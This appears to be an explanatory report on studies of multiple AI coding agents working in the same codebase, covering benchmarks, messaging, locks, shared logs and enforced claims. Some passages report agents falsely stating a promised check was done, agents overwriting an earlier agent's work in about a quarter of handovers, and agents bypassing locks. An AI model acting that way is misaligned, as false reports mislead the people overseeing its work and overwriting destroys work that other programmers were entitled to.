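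Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. These rates don't account for any time agents save by working in parallel.

The benchmark seems to have caused some of the failures. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 feature pairs as broken. But broken tasks also lower a single agent's score, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between single agents and pairs. When the same model worked alone and in pairs on 47 of the remaining tasks, ordinary pairs again did worse.

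### Why the pairs failed

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced conflicting edits for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use, so their changes merged but failed the tests.

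Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong picture of its partner's work even though the partner had described it. One agent announced where it would insert some code, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not keep a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the check was missing from the merged code.
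- In 26%, the agents did not exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

An agent cannot easily tell when its partner's report is false, because it cannot see the partner's copy. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to this difficulty by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot check. That distrust is sensible with a user who might mislead them, but a partner working in a separate copy can make few claims that the agent can check.

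Successful pairs tended to make specific agreements, such as which agent would edit which lines, and to have both agents confirm them. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 51% otherwise. The difference held at most levels of difficulty, but agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other ways.

### Agents that work for different programmers

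The agents in CooperBench know that they have a partner, but in a large company, two programmers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with 155 pairs of requests.

Every pair of requests has a solution that satisfies both. In 85 pairs, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests are incompatible. For example, one programmer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line, and neither version does both. In the other 70 pairs, the agents' changes have to work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that uses the result as a dictionary.

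The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs. Cost is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, the model reads and writes, weighted roughly by price. A cost of 1 is the cost of a single agent given both requests.

| Strategy | Success, incompatible edits | Cost | Success, shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent finishes, then the other starts | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
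| Agents take two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, with free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Checkpoints, with separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each knows the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

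Three open-weight models, each tested in two coding programs, showed a similar pattern. On incompatible edits, they averaged 60% with one agent, 19% when two agents worked in parallel, unaware of each other, and 60% when one agent followed the other.

The messages in this study were better than those in CooperBench. In 88% of conversations about incompatible edits, Claude's agents discussed the disputed code, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before making their first edit. Even agents that agreed on a correct design could fail because they named a variable differently, or because each left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues report that the agents often tried to keep their commitments and still failed, which suggests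 that the main obstacle was coordination rather than unwillingness.

Knowing the partner's request helped because the agents could then decide who should write the disputed code. Runs in which they decided this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for other runs. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew. This works for two agents but defeats the purpose of having many.

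### What coordination costs each agent

When edits were incompatible, agents that used checkpoints and inboxes consumed 91% more tokens than agents that were unaware of each other, but succeeded twice as often. Both groups therefore used almost the same number of tokens per successful pair, about 7 times as many as one single-agent attempt. When one agent waited for the other to finish, the ratio was 2.2. Waiting takes time, though, and with 100 agents the last would have to wait for 99 others.

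An agent that looks only at its own task may see no reason to spend effort on coordination. In 58% of failed parallel runs on incompatible edits, each agent's changes passed its own tests and failed only when combined with the other's. Letting agents debug their work against their own tests raised the joint success rate from 16% to 38%, while a single agent with the tests for both requests reached 98%.

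When one agent follows another, it can create an externality, with the harm falling entirely on whoever went first. When the two agents' edits were incompatible, the second agent overwrote most of the first agent's work in 23% of handovers. The first programmer's request then worked in 37% of runs, compared with 73% without overwriting, while the second programmer's request did about equally well either way. Agents that could see who had made each earlier edit overwrote earlier work twice as often, apparently because they treated those edits as failed attempts at their own task.

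These figures do not show how often agents cause such problems in everyday work, because Mediratta and colleagues selected requests that interact.

### Claims, locks and shared logs

Software teams have several ways to make agents' plans visible before a conflict arises. An agent can claim a task to tell the others that it intends to do it. It can also lock the task, which keeps others from starting the task until the agent releases the lock. A shared log records what each agent has claimed, changed and finished.

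Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested these tools with up to 32 simulated agents that picked tasks from a common pool. The locks were leases, which expire unless the agent renews them, so a crashed agent cannot block a task forever. The table shows the results for 32 agents.

| Tools | Finished work that repeated an earlier task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
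|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 410 | 2.3 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.8 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.0 |

Locks alone did little to prevent repeated work because they only stop two agents from doing a task at the same time. Once an agent finishes and releases the lock, another can take it and do the same task again.

The experiment's design almost guaranteed the fall to 0%. The agents were simple scripts, not language models. They were programmed to skip any task that the record listed as finished, and locks prevented them from working on the same task at the same time. The tasks were also independent of one another, so the experiment did not test whether the agents' changes would work together. Sarkar, who built the software being tested, says that the size of the effect will differ for real agents.

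The log must also be safe to share. If two agents each add a label to the same task in an ordinary file, the later save can erase the earlier label. Sarkar's system stores each action as a separate entry and combines the entries afterwards, so it keeps both labels.

Locks can also leave an agent waiting repeatedly for a lock that others hold. In a run with especially heavy competition for tasks, Sarkar counted 128 such cases with locks alone and 12 when agents could also see what was finished. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had similar trouble with real language-model agents, which held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some crashed while holding a lock, and others changed the shared file without taking the lock.

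Leases limit the damage from a crash, but someone has to choose their length. If a lease is too short, it can expire while an agent is still working, and if it is too long, other agents wait unnecessarily. The leases in Sarkar's system are also advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

### Separating work and enforcing promises

A planner can avoid much of the waiting by dividing the work in advance, as a reservation table does for robots. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that each task declare which parts of the code it will change. Tasks whose declared parts overlap do not run at the same time, and a change to an interface is merged before the code that relies on it. The paper argues that warning agents after an overlap appears is often too late, because they edit within seconds. The schedule helps only if the declarations are accurate and the agents keep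 to them.

This is difficult when an agent discovers halfway through that it needs another file. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore proposes claims that software enforces and that can change as the work proceeds. Its larger test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, had not yet been run. *AECP* (2026) addresses broken promises by recording what each agent commits to and checking the agent's code against that record.

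Relic, a system by Du and colleagues, lets agents turn repeated problems into shared rules. For example, after several failed merges, a team might require a second agent to review every change to an interface. To test whether enforcement matters, Du and colleagues gave the same rules to new teams that had no memory of the earlier work. The teams' software scored 25% for correct behaviour without the rules, 35% when the agents could read them and 41% when Relic also enforced them. On the 47 CooperBench tasks, pairs using Relic succeeded in 28 and a single agent in 26. The pairs did at least as well as the single agent, but the difference is too small to show that they are better.

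In longer projects, teams did better than a single agent even without such rules. A structured team of eight agents fully delivered 14% of the required groups of functions, compared with 8% for one agent. Letting the team make and enforce its own rules raised this to 20%, but increased average token use per run from 4.3 million to 7.3 million.
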